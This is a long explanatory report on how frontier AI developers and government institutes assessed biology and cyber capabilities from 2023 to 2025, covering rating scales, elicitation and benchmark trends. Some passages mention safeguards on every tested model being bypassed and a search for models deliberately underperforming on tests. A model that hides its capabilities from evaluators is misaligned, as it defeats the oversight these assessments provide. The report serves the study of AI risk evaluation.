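# How published assessments of AI biology and cyber capabilities rose from 2023 to 2025, and how much warning they gave

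## What the assessments measure and what would count as a warning

Companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, test each new one for abilities that could help someone do serious harm. They report the results in a system card, a document on safety tests released with the model. Government institutes test many of the same models and publish part of what they find. A capability assessment is a published judgement, based on such tests, of what a model can do in a dangerous field. The conclusions in biology and cybersecurity changed between 2023 and 2025. Early assessments found little or no added help for an attacker, but by 2025 developers were turning on extra safeguards because they could no longer rule out serious help.

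### Why biology and cyber

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the policy behind the company's testing, gives five criteria for tracking a danger closely. There must be a plausible path from AI to the harm, and the ability involved must be measurable. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be new, meaning that nobody could cause it at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021. Finally, it must either happen immediately or be impossible to remedy.

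Biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks meet the criteria. OpenAI's third tracked category, AI that speeds up AI research, is not a form of misuse. Nuclear weapons do not meet the criteria because, as OpenAI points out, the decisive knowledge is classified, fissile material is hard to get, and nobody can study the subject fully outside a classified setting. Developers often issue ratings for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together, but most of the evidence tends to come from biology. OpenAI gives biology priority over chemistry because the potential harm is greater.

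Tests can measure cyber capabilities more directly than biology capabilities. A hacking task happens entirely on computers, so a tester can watch a model carry it out. Laboratory work is physical, so most biology tests instead measure a model's knowledge and the advice it gives.

The tests are ultimately meant to measure uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the internet or other existing tools alone. Suppose forty people who have never repaired a bicycle get two hours to fix a brake. Twenty may use only the internet, and the other twenty may also use an AI model. Six people in the first group succeed and eleven in the second, so the success rate is 30% without the model and 55% with it. A report could correctly give the difference as 25 percentage points, 1.8 times the success rate or 2.9 times the odds. The model might also answer every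 question about brakes perfectly and provide no uplift, if repair videos already help beginners as much as anything could.

The size of the uplift depends on the comparison, which varies by source. OpenAI's biology threshold compares the model with the tools of 2021. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, describes the more common design, in which the comparison group has basic internet access, and warns that search engines now include AI. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, uplift means help beyond what the person already knows, which is easier to show. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the word "uplift" also presupposes an improvement, when a trial may find no effect or a harmful one.

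### Who publishes, and what each can see

Most of the published assessments come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each developer has its own models' weights, the numbers learned in training that make a model work, so it can test unfinished versions, retrain a model for a test and remove its refusals. Outsiders normally lack at least some of this access. Developers do not have the same access to their rivals' unreleased models, or to what intelligence services know about people seeking weapons. The company that runs the tests also decides the model's rating and whether to release it.

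The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name, along with a narrower remit, in 2025. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 systems, a breadth that lets one team put the same questions to competing companies' models. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) adds that AISI tests models both before and after deployment and works with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies. But AISI has less access to models than their developers do. It sends requests to a model through an interface, sometimes before release, and often cannot retrain the model. For its first two years, it shared results mainly with government and the companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The trends report, published in December 2025, does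 not label specific models, so readers can track progress at the frontier but cannot tell which company's system reached which score.

The US counterpart has had three names. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (ASME, *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*). It became CAISSI after an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Mondaq, *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"*). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its remit covers unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements with developers, as well as foreign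 systems and joint work with the Defense Department and the intelligence community. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI among the companies that have agreed to testing before and after release.

The public sees little of this now. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported, in La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, that the center had stopped publishing its research and that its $10 million a year was about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The center, CAISSI, did help write guidance that autumn on responding to AI incidents, described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, but that guidance does not show how capable a given model is.

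### From question sets to trials with people

The easiest test to run is a set of questions that software can mark. AISI keeps two private sets, one in chemistry and one in biology, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on experiment design, laboratory technique and general knowledge. It also had people with PhDs or equivalent experience answer the questions, and their scores, 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, are the expert baseline. The best models of 2025 beat the biology baseline by about 60% in relative terms, which means they scored roughly 61% (1.6 times 38%). Outscoring specialists on hard written questions does not show that a model could do their jobs.

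Question sets also become less useful over time. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models learn widely circulated tests, so Scale withheld the data for the 600-question chemistry set it built with CAISSI.

Protocol-writing tests require more of the model, which has to produce full step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. At AISI, two grading models mark the result out of ten, and a score below five means that at least one essential component is missing. AISI then had selected protocols tried in a real laboratory to check the scores. In troubleshooting tests, the model has to give advice on an experiment that has gone wrong, sometimes with a photograph to work from. These tests are arguably closer to a beginner's real difficulty, since people without training may struggle to follow even good instructions.

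Agent tasks give the model tools and let it act. In cybersecurity, these are usually capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must find a hidden string of text (the flag) in a deliberately vulnerable system. A cyber range is a harder test in which the model must chain together many steps in a simulated network. One of AISI's versions has nine flags along the way.

The number of attempts matters in agent tasks. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a task on each independent try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves each of ten tasks one time in ten has a pass@1 of 10%, but its expected pass@10 is about 65%. A model that always solves one of the tasks and never solves the other nine also has a pass@1 of 10%, and its pass@10 is still 10%. Pass@10 is the more relevant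 figure for an attacker who can retry easily and can tell when an attempt has worked. Hackers are often in that position, but a novice in a laboratory rarely is, since they may be unable to tell the one good answer from nine bad ones.

In expert red-teaming, a specialist probes the model and judges its responses instead of giving it a fixed test. This can find things that no question set anticipated, but the results depend heavily on who does the probing and for how long. The uplift trial, the most expensive kind of assessment, compares people who have access to a model with people who do not. It is the only kind that measures uplift directly. Researchers disagree about the aim of these trials. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues for describing how AI changes what people do rather than giving a single yes or no on whether uplift occurred.

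Which tests a model gets depends on what they cost. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model its framework covers, and it sets in advance the scores that would suggest a threshold may be near. It adds laboratory studies and outside experts when its internal safety group asks for more evidence. The evidence for a typical release therefore comes mostly from the cheaper, less informative tests.

### Why a score is normally a lower bound

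A test can show that a model is able to do a task, but it can't show that the model is unable to, because several other things could explain a failure under the test conditions.

Refusal is the simplest reason a model can score below its ability. Developers train released models to turn down dangerous requests, and in a test score a refusal looks like a wrong answer. Testers therefore use a helpful-only model, a version trained without refusals, to measure what the model can do. Its results are a reasonable estimate of what a determined attacker could get from the released model, because AISI found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, and the answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

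The larger problem is how much effort goes into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, surrounding software or extra training. AISI spent two weeks improving the software around a single model, without changing the model itself, and its score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved setup also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the computing budget that the ordinary one needed. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, in which differences in elicitation on certain agent tasks were much larger than differences between model versions. The paper treats a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation as a claim about a test configuration. A rise between two system cards may therefore come partly from better testing.

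Nobody has a good rule for when to stop trying to improve a model's test performance. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that further improvement is always possible. It discusses putting in more effort than an attacker would, calls this probably too conservative, and leaves the question open. OpenAI aims for the high end of what attackers might manage but still treats any single round of tests as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". A model might also underperform deliberately. AISI searched more than 2,700 test transcripts for signs of this and found none in which a model reasoned, unprompted, about underperforming, though it says its methods could miss some cases.

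The word "normally" is needed because scores can also be too high, as when a model has seen the test questions in training. The bound applies to the task in the test, not to harm in the world, which cost, delay and practical obstacles make harder to cause.

A high score on a fresh, well-built test is good evidence of ability, but a low score is weak evidence of safety. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends a safety margin for this reason, which in practice means acting before a score reaches the level that causes concern.

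### When a warning is usable

This report examines whether assessed ability rose gradually enough from 2023 to 2025 to warn the people who needed warning. A warning is usable if it identifies a capability before AI systems have it, and if the people warned believe it and have time to act.

It is hard to give a warning before a model has the capability. If scores are lower bounds, a model may have had an ability for months before any test revealed it, so the first published sign can be late without anyone noticing. A warning also has to name the capability, because a health agency or a software company cannot tell from a general rise in science scores what to prepare for. It helps if developers set a capability threshold in advance, meaning the level of ability at which they have committed to stronger safeguards. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) says thresholds must be settled while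 the test is being designed. Otherwise, people will only start arguing about what a score means once it arrives, which uses up the time the warning was supposed to provide.

Whether people believe a warning depends on who publishes it and who can read it. Readers may see a developer's alarming results as advertising and its reassuring results as self-interest, while a government result that stays inside government persuades very few people. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders know of or anticipate a capability and when malicious actors can use it in practice. How long that buffer needs to be depends on who is responding. A developer may be able to add a filter in weeks, whereas a hospital network may need years to replace old software.

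A gradual rise makes all four conditions more likely to hold but guarantees none of them. Two invented series of scores illustrate this. Each gives results out of 100 on a dangerous-capability test for models released every six months. The threshold is 60, and the responsible agency needs twelve months to prepare.

| Months since first release | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
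| Series A | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Series B | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 62 |

Series A rises very smoothly. Extending its trend line at month 12 would have predicted the crossing at month 30, 18 months ahead. But every system card correctly describes its model as giving no meaningful added help, and the agency relies on these verdicts rather than the trend. It starts work at month 24, when the score reaches 50, and finishes at month 36, six months after the crossing.

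In Series B the scores stay flat for two years and then jump, and extrapolating from the early scores would not have predicted the jump. In the card at month 12, however, the developer reports both a score of 6 and that the same model reached 45 after two weeks of extra work on its tools, and names the skill that made the difference. The agency believes the report, starts at once and is ready at month 24, six months before the jump. If the developer had reported only the 6, the agency would have had no reason to start.

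## Reading a risk rating and the sequence of verdicts

Outside readers of system cards, much like the agency in the invented example, rely on what developers concluded about each model. Developers usually state those conclusions as a risk rating, which is a level on the developer's own scale, such as Medium, High or ASL-3. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each wrote a scale and revised it before the end of 2025, so to interpret a rating, a reader needs to know which company issued it and which version of the scale applied at the time.

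### OpenAI's four levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated each kind of risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical. The company called the boundaries between levels speculative and expected to refine them. The definitions for CBRN weapons and cyberattacks, slightly condensed, are below.

| Level | CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Information about as useful as textbooks and search engines | Help, if any, only with non-programming work such as translation; no meaningful ability to carry out parts of an attack |
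| Medium | Meaningfully better help for existing experts to create a known threat | Large productivity gains for attackers on key tasks, for example a more than twofold time saving |
| High | Enables an expert to develop a novel threat, or helps anyone with basic training (such as an introductory university biology course) to create a threat | Finds and develops high-value exploits against hardened targets without human intervention, or carries out a whole attack from a detailed strategy |
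| Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or helps anyone at all to create a known one, or completes the full engineering cycle through connected equipment without human intervention | Finds and develops working exploits for unknown flaws of every severity in all software, or devises and carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal alone |

An exploit is a working method of using a software flaw to break into a system, and a hardened target is a system that its owners have taken care to protect.

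The levels for weapons depend mainly on who can benefit. At Medium, only experts benefit, and OpenAI considered the risk limited because they already have the expertise. The levels for cyberattacks depend mainly on how much of a human attacker's work the model takes over. OpenAI left the discovery of software flaws out of its definition of Low because, in its view, the harm comes from turning a flaw into an attack. A model that was very good at finding flaws but poor at using them could therefore have stayed at Low.

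Each model received two ratings per category, one before safeguards (pre-mitigation) and one after (post-mitigation). OpenAI could release a model only if its post-mitigation rating was Medium or below, and could develop it further only if that rating was High or below. The Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders, reviewed the test results and then used its own judgement to assign the ratings. OpenAI (2024) released o1-preview and o1-mini, two models trained to reason at length before answering. As a precaution, the group gave these models the same ratings before and after safeguards.

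A model's overall rating was its highest rating in any category, which can mislead people. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) rates GPT-4o Low for both biological threats and cybersecurity. The model's overall rating is Medium only because it narrowly reached Medium for persuasion, a category that OpenAI has since dropped. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies, displays a supposed excerpt from the card that rates GPT-4o Medium for both CBRN and cybersecurity. Confusion with the overall rating may explain the mistake. Readers can catch such errors by checking ratings in the developer's own document.

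OpenAI wanted the lower levels to give early warning and expected a graded scale to help it get ahead of escalating threats. It also planned to forecast how each risk would develop so it would have time to prepare.

### What changed in April 2025

OpenAI replaced this framework on 15 April 2025 and removed the Low and Medium levels, explaining that they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work. This is reasonable from the company's side, since neither level stopped a release. But outsiders lost the only rating change that showed growing ability below High, the move from Low to Medium. OpenAI now rates a model as below High, at High or at Critical.

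OpenAI also rewrote the thresholds. In biology and chemistry, High now means that a model gives a "novice", someone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help to create a known threat. The use of a fixed baseline, the tools of 2021, is also new. The 2023 definition of Low made the comparison with existing resources, which improve every year, so the bar could have risen over time.

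The 2025 definition of High has no clause about experts and novel threats. A model that could help a trained virologist devise a new but fairly weak threat, but could do nothing for a student, would have been High in 2023 and would be below High under the 2025 wording. OpenAI had included weak novel threats in 2023 because it saw them as a leading indicator of catastrophic ones. Critical also became narrower. Helping a complete beginner create a known threat used to be enough for Critical, but under the new wording it would count only towards High. OpenAI also removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the rated category, so "High in CBRN" and "High in biological and chemical" do not cover the same threats.

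In cybersecurity the change arguably went the other way. A model now reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets (previously just "hardened") or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. Critical now requires exploits in many hardened, real-world critical systems, rather than across all software projects. That standard is still very demanding, but a model could meet it earlier.

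The two versions also treat safeguards differently. In 2023, safeguards could lower a model's rating from High to Medium, which made the model eligible for release. Since April 2025, the rating has described the model's capabilities, and safeguards don't lower it. OpenAI can release a model rated High once its leadership accepts that the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. It has committed to halting further development of a model rated Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards.

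A High rating could come with weaker safeguards in a later year, because OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections. OpenAI would first have to judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce it publicly. It would also have to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

### Anthropic's safety levels and Google DeepMind's critical levels

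Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. In the versions that applied in 2025, an ASL is a standard of protection against theft of the model's weights and misuse of the model. Most of Anthropic's earlier models were at ASL-2. The stricter ASL-3 applies when a model reaches a capability threshold, or when Anthropic cannot show that the model falls short of one.

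The relevant threshold for biology is CBRN-3, the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science or engineering degree, to create or obtain CBRN weapons and deploy them. In March 2025 Anthropic added CBRN-4, which concerns substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. These labels lasted through the end of 2025, and CB-1 and CB-2 came later.

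Anthropic set no equivalent threshold for cyberattacks. It tested its models' hacking abilities and discussed the results in its system cards, but no score on those tests would by itself have moved a model from ASL-2 to ASL-3. A model's ASL therefore gives very little information about its cyber risk.

Google DeepMind introduced its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. When Google DeepMind assessed Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model would reach the first CBRN level if it could significantly assist an actor with few resources, substantially increasing that actor's ability to cause mass casualties. It would reach the first cyber uplift level if it could help with high-impact attacks enough to cut their overall cost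 by a factor of ten or more.

For each critical level, Google DeepMind also sets an alert threshold, a test result it expects a model to reach before the level itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the cyber alert threshold without reaching the critical level, which the company took as a sign that a later version might reach it within months. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that spends longer reasoning, passed the CBRN alert threshold in August 2025. Of the three scales in 2025, only this one had a formal step designed to come before the dangerous level.

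### Why ratings do not translate between companies

The three biology thresholds all concern people without specialist training or large resources, but their differences matter for a model near a threshold. A hypothetical model might enable a biology graduate to create a known biological threat but give no useful help with deploying it. OpenAI's 2025 wording covers only creation, so the model would be rated High. Anthropic's threshold covers creating or obtaining a weapon and deploying it, so a strict reader could place the model below CBRN-3. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether the help substantially raised the graduate's ability to cause mass casualties. The three companies could therefore apply their policies honestly to the same test results and publish different verdicts.

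Cyber ratings are even harder to compare. Another hypothetical model cuts the cost of a serious attack by skilled criminals to a tenth of what it was, but a person still has to direct every stage. That meets the wording of Google DeepMind's first cyber level. OpenAI's definition of High gives automation as its main example, and its advisory group could reasonably decide either way. Anthropic would have no cyber threshold to apply.

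The number of steps on a scale also affects how much change its ratings can show. OpenAI's biology rating rose from Low for GPT-4o in August 2024 to Medium for o1-preview in September. Anthropic's models stayed at ASL-2 from Claude 3 in March 2024 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. But Anthropic's scale had no step between ordinary models and CBRN-3, so a change like the one from Low to Medium would not have altered its models' rating. The constant rating therefore doesn't show that the danger from its models stayed the same. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it said there was a substantial chance that its next model would need ASL-3 protections.

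### What a rating can hide

In September 2024 OpenAI found that o1-preview could help experts with the operational planning of reproducing a known biological threat, which met the definition of Medium risk. The company added that the model did not enable non-experts to create such threats, because it could not replace hands-on laboratory skill. The *o3-mini System Card* gives the same ratings as the o1-preview card, Medium for CBRN and Low for cybersecurity.

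On 16 April 2025, the day after the new framework appeared, OpenAI (2025) released o3 and o4-mini. It repeated the finding about experts almost word for word, but now concluded that the models did not reach High. A reader who followed only the ratings would have seen that the Medium rating was gone, and might have taken this for an improvement in safety. Below the rating, OpenAI made the more important statement that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices, and that it expected them to cross the threshold in the near future.

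OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025), published on 25 February, gives a Medium rating for both CBRN and cybersecurity to deep research, a tool that carries out long investigations on the internet. According to the card, the tool ran on an early version of o3. Closely related versions of one model therefore received "Medium" in February and "does not reach High" fifty days later. The wording changed because the framework had a new scale, so the change does not show whether the model's ability rose or fell.

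A rating level that covers a wide range can also hide a large rise in ability. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 1% of professional-level capture-the-flag challenges with ten attempts at each, and that o3 solved 59% with twelve. The two sets of challenges were different, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is probably too large for that to explain all of it. Both models would be rated below High on the 2025 scale, while the old scale could have given them different ratings.

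Conversely, a small improvement can change a model's rating if the model was already just below a boundary. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse websites and run code for a user, as High in biology after what its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) described as an incremental improvement on models that were already close. Whether a rating changed is therefore weak evidence of how much a model improved.

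### The verdicts from GPT-4 to the end of 2025

The table lists the main verdicts in order. Each date is the month of the release or of the document that contains the verdict. "As a precaution" means that the developer treated the model as if it had reached a threshold because its tests could not rule that out.

| Date | Model | Developer | Biology or CBRN | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | No rating (no scale yet) | No rating (no scale yet) |
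| Jul 2023 | Claude 2 | Anthropic | ASL-2 (from Sep 2023) | No threshold |
| Mar 2024 | Claude 3 | Anthropic | ASL-2 | No threshold |
| Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | ASL-2 | No threshold |
| Aug 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | Low | Low |
| Sep 2024 | o1-preview, o1-mini | OpenAI | Medium | Low |
| Jan 2025 | o3-mini | OpenAI | Medium | Low |
| Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | ASL-2 | No threshold |
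| Feb 2025 | Deep research | OpenAI | Medium | Medium |
| Apr 2025 | o3, o4-mini | OpenAI | Below High | Below High |
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | ASL-2 | No threshold |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | ASL-3, as a precaution | No threshold |
| Jun 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | Below critical level | Below critical level |
| Jul 2025 | ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | High, as a precaution | Below High |
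| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | High, as a precaution | Below High |
| Sep 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | ASL-3 | No threshold |
| Oct 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | ASL-2 | No threshold |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | Below critical level | Below critical level |
| Nov 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | ASL-3 | No threshold |

The biology verdicts changed most between May and August 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI both turned on stronger safeguards for their leading models. Neither company claimed then to have shown that its model could give the help described in the threshold. OpenAI wrote that it lacked definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do so. The verdicts from that summer therefore show that the companies had lost confidence in their earlier reassurances, which is a weaker finding than proof of danger.

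Biology and cyber ratings did not rise together. In this table, no model reaches a developer's upper cyber thresholds before the end of 2025, and the highest cyber rating is Medium, for deep research. Part of the difference comes from the scales, because Anthropic had no cyber threshold and OpenAI stopped using Medium in April. The cyber ratings would have changed almost as little even if cyber abilities had been rising quickly throughout the year.

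Ratings also sometimes fall from one release to the next. Claude Haiku 4.5 received ASL-2 a month after Claude Sonnet 4.5 received ASL-3, because Haiku is smaller and less capable. A fair comparison over time has to follow only each company's most capable model.

### What government institutes publish instead

AISI and its US counterpart publish scores and comparisons with human experts and other models, rather than ratings on a scale of this kind. In late 2024, for example, the two institutes released joint reports on an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on o1 that compared each model's results with those of earlier systems. Such reports can show that one model outperforms another, but not whether either has crossed a company's threshold. AISI's finding that the best models outscore specialists on written biology questions does not show this either, because OpenAI's definition of High does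 not state what score on those questions would correspond to meaningful help for a novice.

Some of this work reaches the public only as a mention in a developer's document. Before releasing o3, OpenAI gave the US institute early access to test its cyber and biological capabilities, and gave the UK institute access to test its cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, its autonomy and an early version of its safeguards. The card's section on outside assessments summarises findings from three non-governmental evaluators but gives no results from either institute. One of the three, the security company Pattern Labs, concluded that o3 would give only limited assistance to a moderately skilled attacker. This verdict is easier to interpret than "below High" because it specifies who would benefit and by roughly how much.

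Scores are better than ratings for following a trend. OpenAI's change of scale in April 2025 interrupted its sequence of verdicts during an important year. A government institute that keeps giving new models the same questions can continue its series even if companies change their definitions, at least until the models answer nearly all of the questions correctly.

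## Comparing biology test scores across model generations

The UK institute, AISI, gave the same written biology test to models released between 2022 and October 2025. The 2022 models scored 0.4 below the expert baseline on AISI's relative scale. A model first passed the baseline at the beginning of 2024, and by 2025 the best models were 0.6 above it. AISI did not start testing until November 2023, so it must have tested the 2022 models later and plotted them by release date. Nobody could therefore have used the first part of the rise as a warning in 2022.

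### Reading AISI's relative scores

AISI's report does not print a formula for these numbers, but it treats +0.6 as meaning 60% above the experts. That fits the usual calculation:

relative score = (model's score − expert score) ÷ expert score

AISI's figures can't be differences in percentage points, because the experts scored 38% and a model 40 points below them would have scored −2%. The table uses the formula to convert the figures back into ordinary scores.

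| Test | Expert score | Relative score | Implied model score | Highest possible relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions, 2022 | 38% | −0.4 | about 23% | +1.63 |
| Biology questions, 2025 | 38% | +0.6 | about 61% | +1.63 |
| Biology troubleshooting, 2025 | 44% | almost +0.9 | about 83% | +1.27 |

The scale starts at −1, for a model that gets nothing right, and its maximum depends on how well the experts did. This makes relative scores from different tests hard to compare. A model that gets 60% of the marks has a relative score of +0.58 on the biology questions but only +0.25 on the chemistry questions, where the experts scored 48%.

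The biology score rose by about 15 percentage points between 2022 and early 2024, and by about 23 more by 2025. The first period lasted one to two years and the second at most 21 months, so the score rose by roughly 8 to 15 points a year at first and by at least 13 a year afterwards. The rise may therefore have sped up or kept the same pace.

Sampling error can't explain a rise of this size. AISI normally runs each task ten times and calculates its success rate, then gets the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of those rates by the square root of the number of tasks. Rates between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation much above 0.5, so with 280 questions the standard error is about 3 percentage points at most.

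The lines in AISI's charts track the best score so far, so they never go down when a new model does worse. For some models from before 2025, AISI tested a later version but used the original release date, which it says could make progress look slower than it was.

### Troubleshooting, protocols and images

On AISI's written troubleshooting questions, a model first beat the experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model that AISI tested beat them. The best score rose from the experts' 44% to about 83% in roughly sixteen months, much faster than the score on the biology questions as a whole. AI models grade the answers, and AISI is still working out how to validate the grading, so part of the gain could come from newer models writing in a style that the graders score higher.

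Models could not write full protocols that might work until later. AISI tracks three long protocol-writing tasks, and models first gave feasible answers in late 2024, when scores reached the pass mark of five out of ten. Even if the average score rose steadily from three to six, users would see a sudden change, from instructions that cannot work to instructions that might.

AISI's image questions simulate a beginner asking for help with a photograph, such as one of colonies in a petri dish or a reading on an instrument. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on the three tasks. Models first outperformed them in mid-2025, about a year after doing so on written troubleshooting. Until shortly before mid-2025, the models' answers to the image questions were far worse than the advice a PhD student in a relevant laboratory could give. Forecasters could have treated the written troubleshooting result as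 an early sign of this ability, but AISI published neither result until December 2025.

By 2025, models still struggled to design a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering, from start to finish. To design one on a computer, a model must identify the right sequences, retrieve them, join them in order and format the result. In the easier version of AISI's test, the model receives the database keys for the sequences. In the harder version, it must work out which sequences it needs and where to find them. Models could often retrieve the sequences even in the harder version, but they sometimes joined them in the wrong order. AISI nevertheless expects the help with retrieval to shorten the work from weeks to days for some users.

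The joint US and UK reports of late 2024 each cover one new model at a single date, so they do not extend any of these series.

### OpenAI's tests from GPT-4o to o1-preview

OpenAI's results from September 2024 are useful because it ran several tests on the same models at the same time. It compared GPT-4o with versions of o1-mini and o1-preview on two sets of multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public biology benchmark by the research organisation FutureHouse. ProtocolQA has 108 questions on troubleshooting laboratory protocols, and Cloning Scenarios has 33 on the steps of molecular cloning, the copying and joining of DNA. OpenAI scored each model on its consensus answer across 32 attempts.

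On ProtocolQA, GPT-4o scored 57.4%, a near-final version of o1-preview scored 73.1%, and the final version scored 81%. About a third of the gain between the two generations therefore came from the last changes to o1-preview, so a reader who saw only the near-final score would have underestimated the gain.

The cloning scores hardly changed between GPT-4o and o1. GPT-4o and three of the four o1 versions each answered 13 of the 33 questions correctly (39.4%), and the other o1 version answered 12. With so few questions, the standard error is about 8.5 points, so a real improvement of several points could have gone unnoticed.

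A year later the cloning questions were no longer a weak point. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, published that November, reports scores of 0.758 on Cloning Scenarios and 0.907 on ProtocolQA. These correspond to 25 of 33 and 98 of 108, so Anthropic probably used the same questions. The set-up was different, since Anthropic put ten worked examples in the prompt and let the model reason at length. That may explain some of the 36-point gain in cloning, but probably not most of it. Without scores from the months in between, readers cannot tell whether the ability rose gradually or all at once.

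OpenAI also used multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people normally learn by doing the work or from knowing those who do. It wrote the questions with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific and never published them. GPT-4o scored 66.7%, and the o1 versions scored between 66.7% and 70%. OpenAI called the highest score a non-trivial improvement, which seems generous for a gap of about three points, especially since it came from the smaller o1-mini.

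The same models improved much more at writing long answers than on the multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge. Forty-four biology experts made 5,575 comparisons, each between a model's answer and a human expert's answer to the same question. The human answers came from the top three that experts with internet access had written in an earlier study. The judges preferred GPT-4o's answer for accuracy 51.5% of the time, and preferred the answer from a version of o1-preview without safeguards 72.4% of the time.

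Newer models did not consistently outperform older ones at operating software. OpenAI gave agents three computer tasks of the kind a laboratory assistant might do, with ten attempts at each. GPT-4 Turbo, the oldest model tested, completed one task in all ten attempts using browsing software, while GPT-4o completed it only once with the same software. o1-preview completed another of the tasks in every attempt with one set-up and in none with a different set-up. OpenAI concluded that models could not yet automate this work. The scores seem to have depended at least as much on the software around the model as on the model's generation.

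### What ChatGPT agent added

OpenAI made ProtocolQA harder by removing the answer options, so a model had to work out the correction itself. It gave this version to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. The median expert scored 42%, and the experts' consensus answers scored 54%. In April 2025 OpenAI reported 43% for a helpful-only version of o3 with internet access. The company then took further steps to stop the model from finding the answers online, and the score fell. In July every model it tested, including ChatGPT agent, scored below the median expert.

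AISI found that every frontier model beat specialists at open-ended troubleshooting, while OpenAI found that none did. The tests used different questions, graders and experts, so a claim that models have passed experts at troubleshooting needs to name the test.

ChatGPT agent had the highest score on the open-ended protocol questions, but the tacit-knowledge results changed little. OpenAI reported that all the models it tested outscored the 80th-percentile PhD expert (63%) but none beat the experts' consensus score (80%). GPT-4o had already scored within that range the year before, at 66.7%. If the questions were the same, as OpenAI's identical description suggests, the best score rose by at most about 13 points between GPT-4o and ChatGPT agent.

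SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, tested ChatGPT agent for new abilities by giving it questions that o3 usually got wrong and some that o3 always got right. On the virology questions, ChatGPT agent did about as well as o3, answering the 10 easy ones correctly and failing the 15 hard ones. On two other sets it scored lower than o3, apparently because the product changed during testing and began answering after about fifteen seconds of reasoning. Those lower scores don't measure what the model could do when it worked properly.

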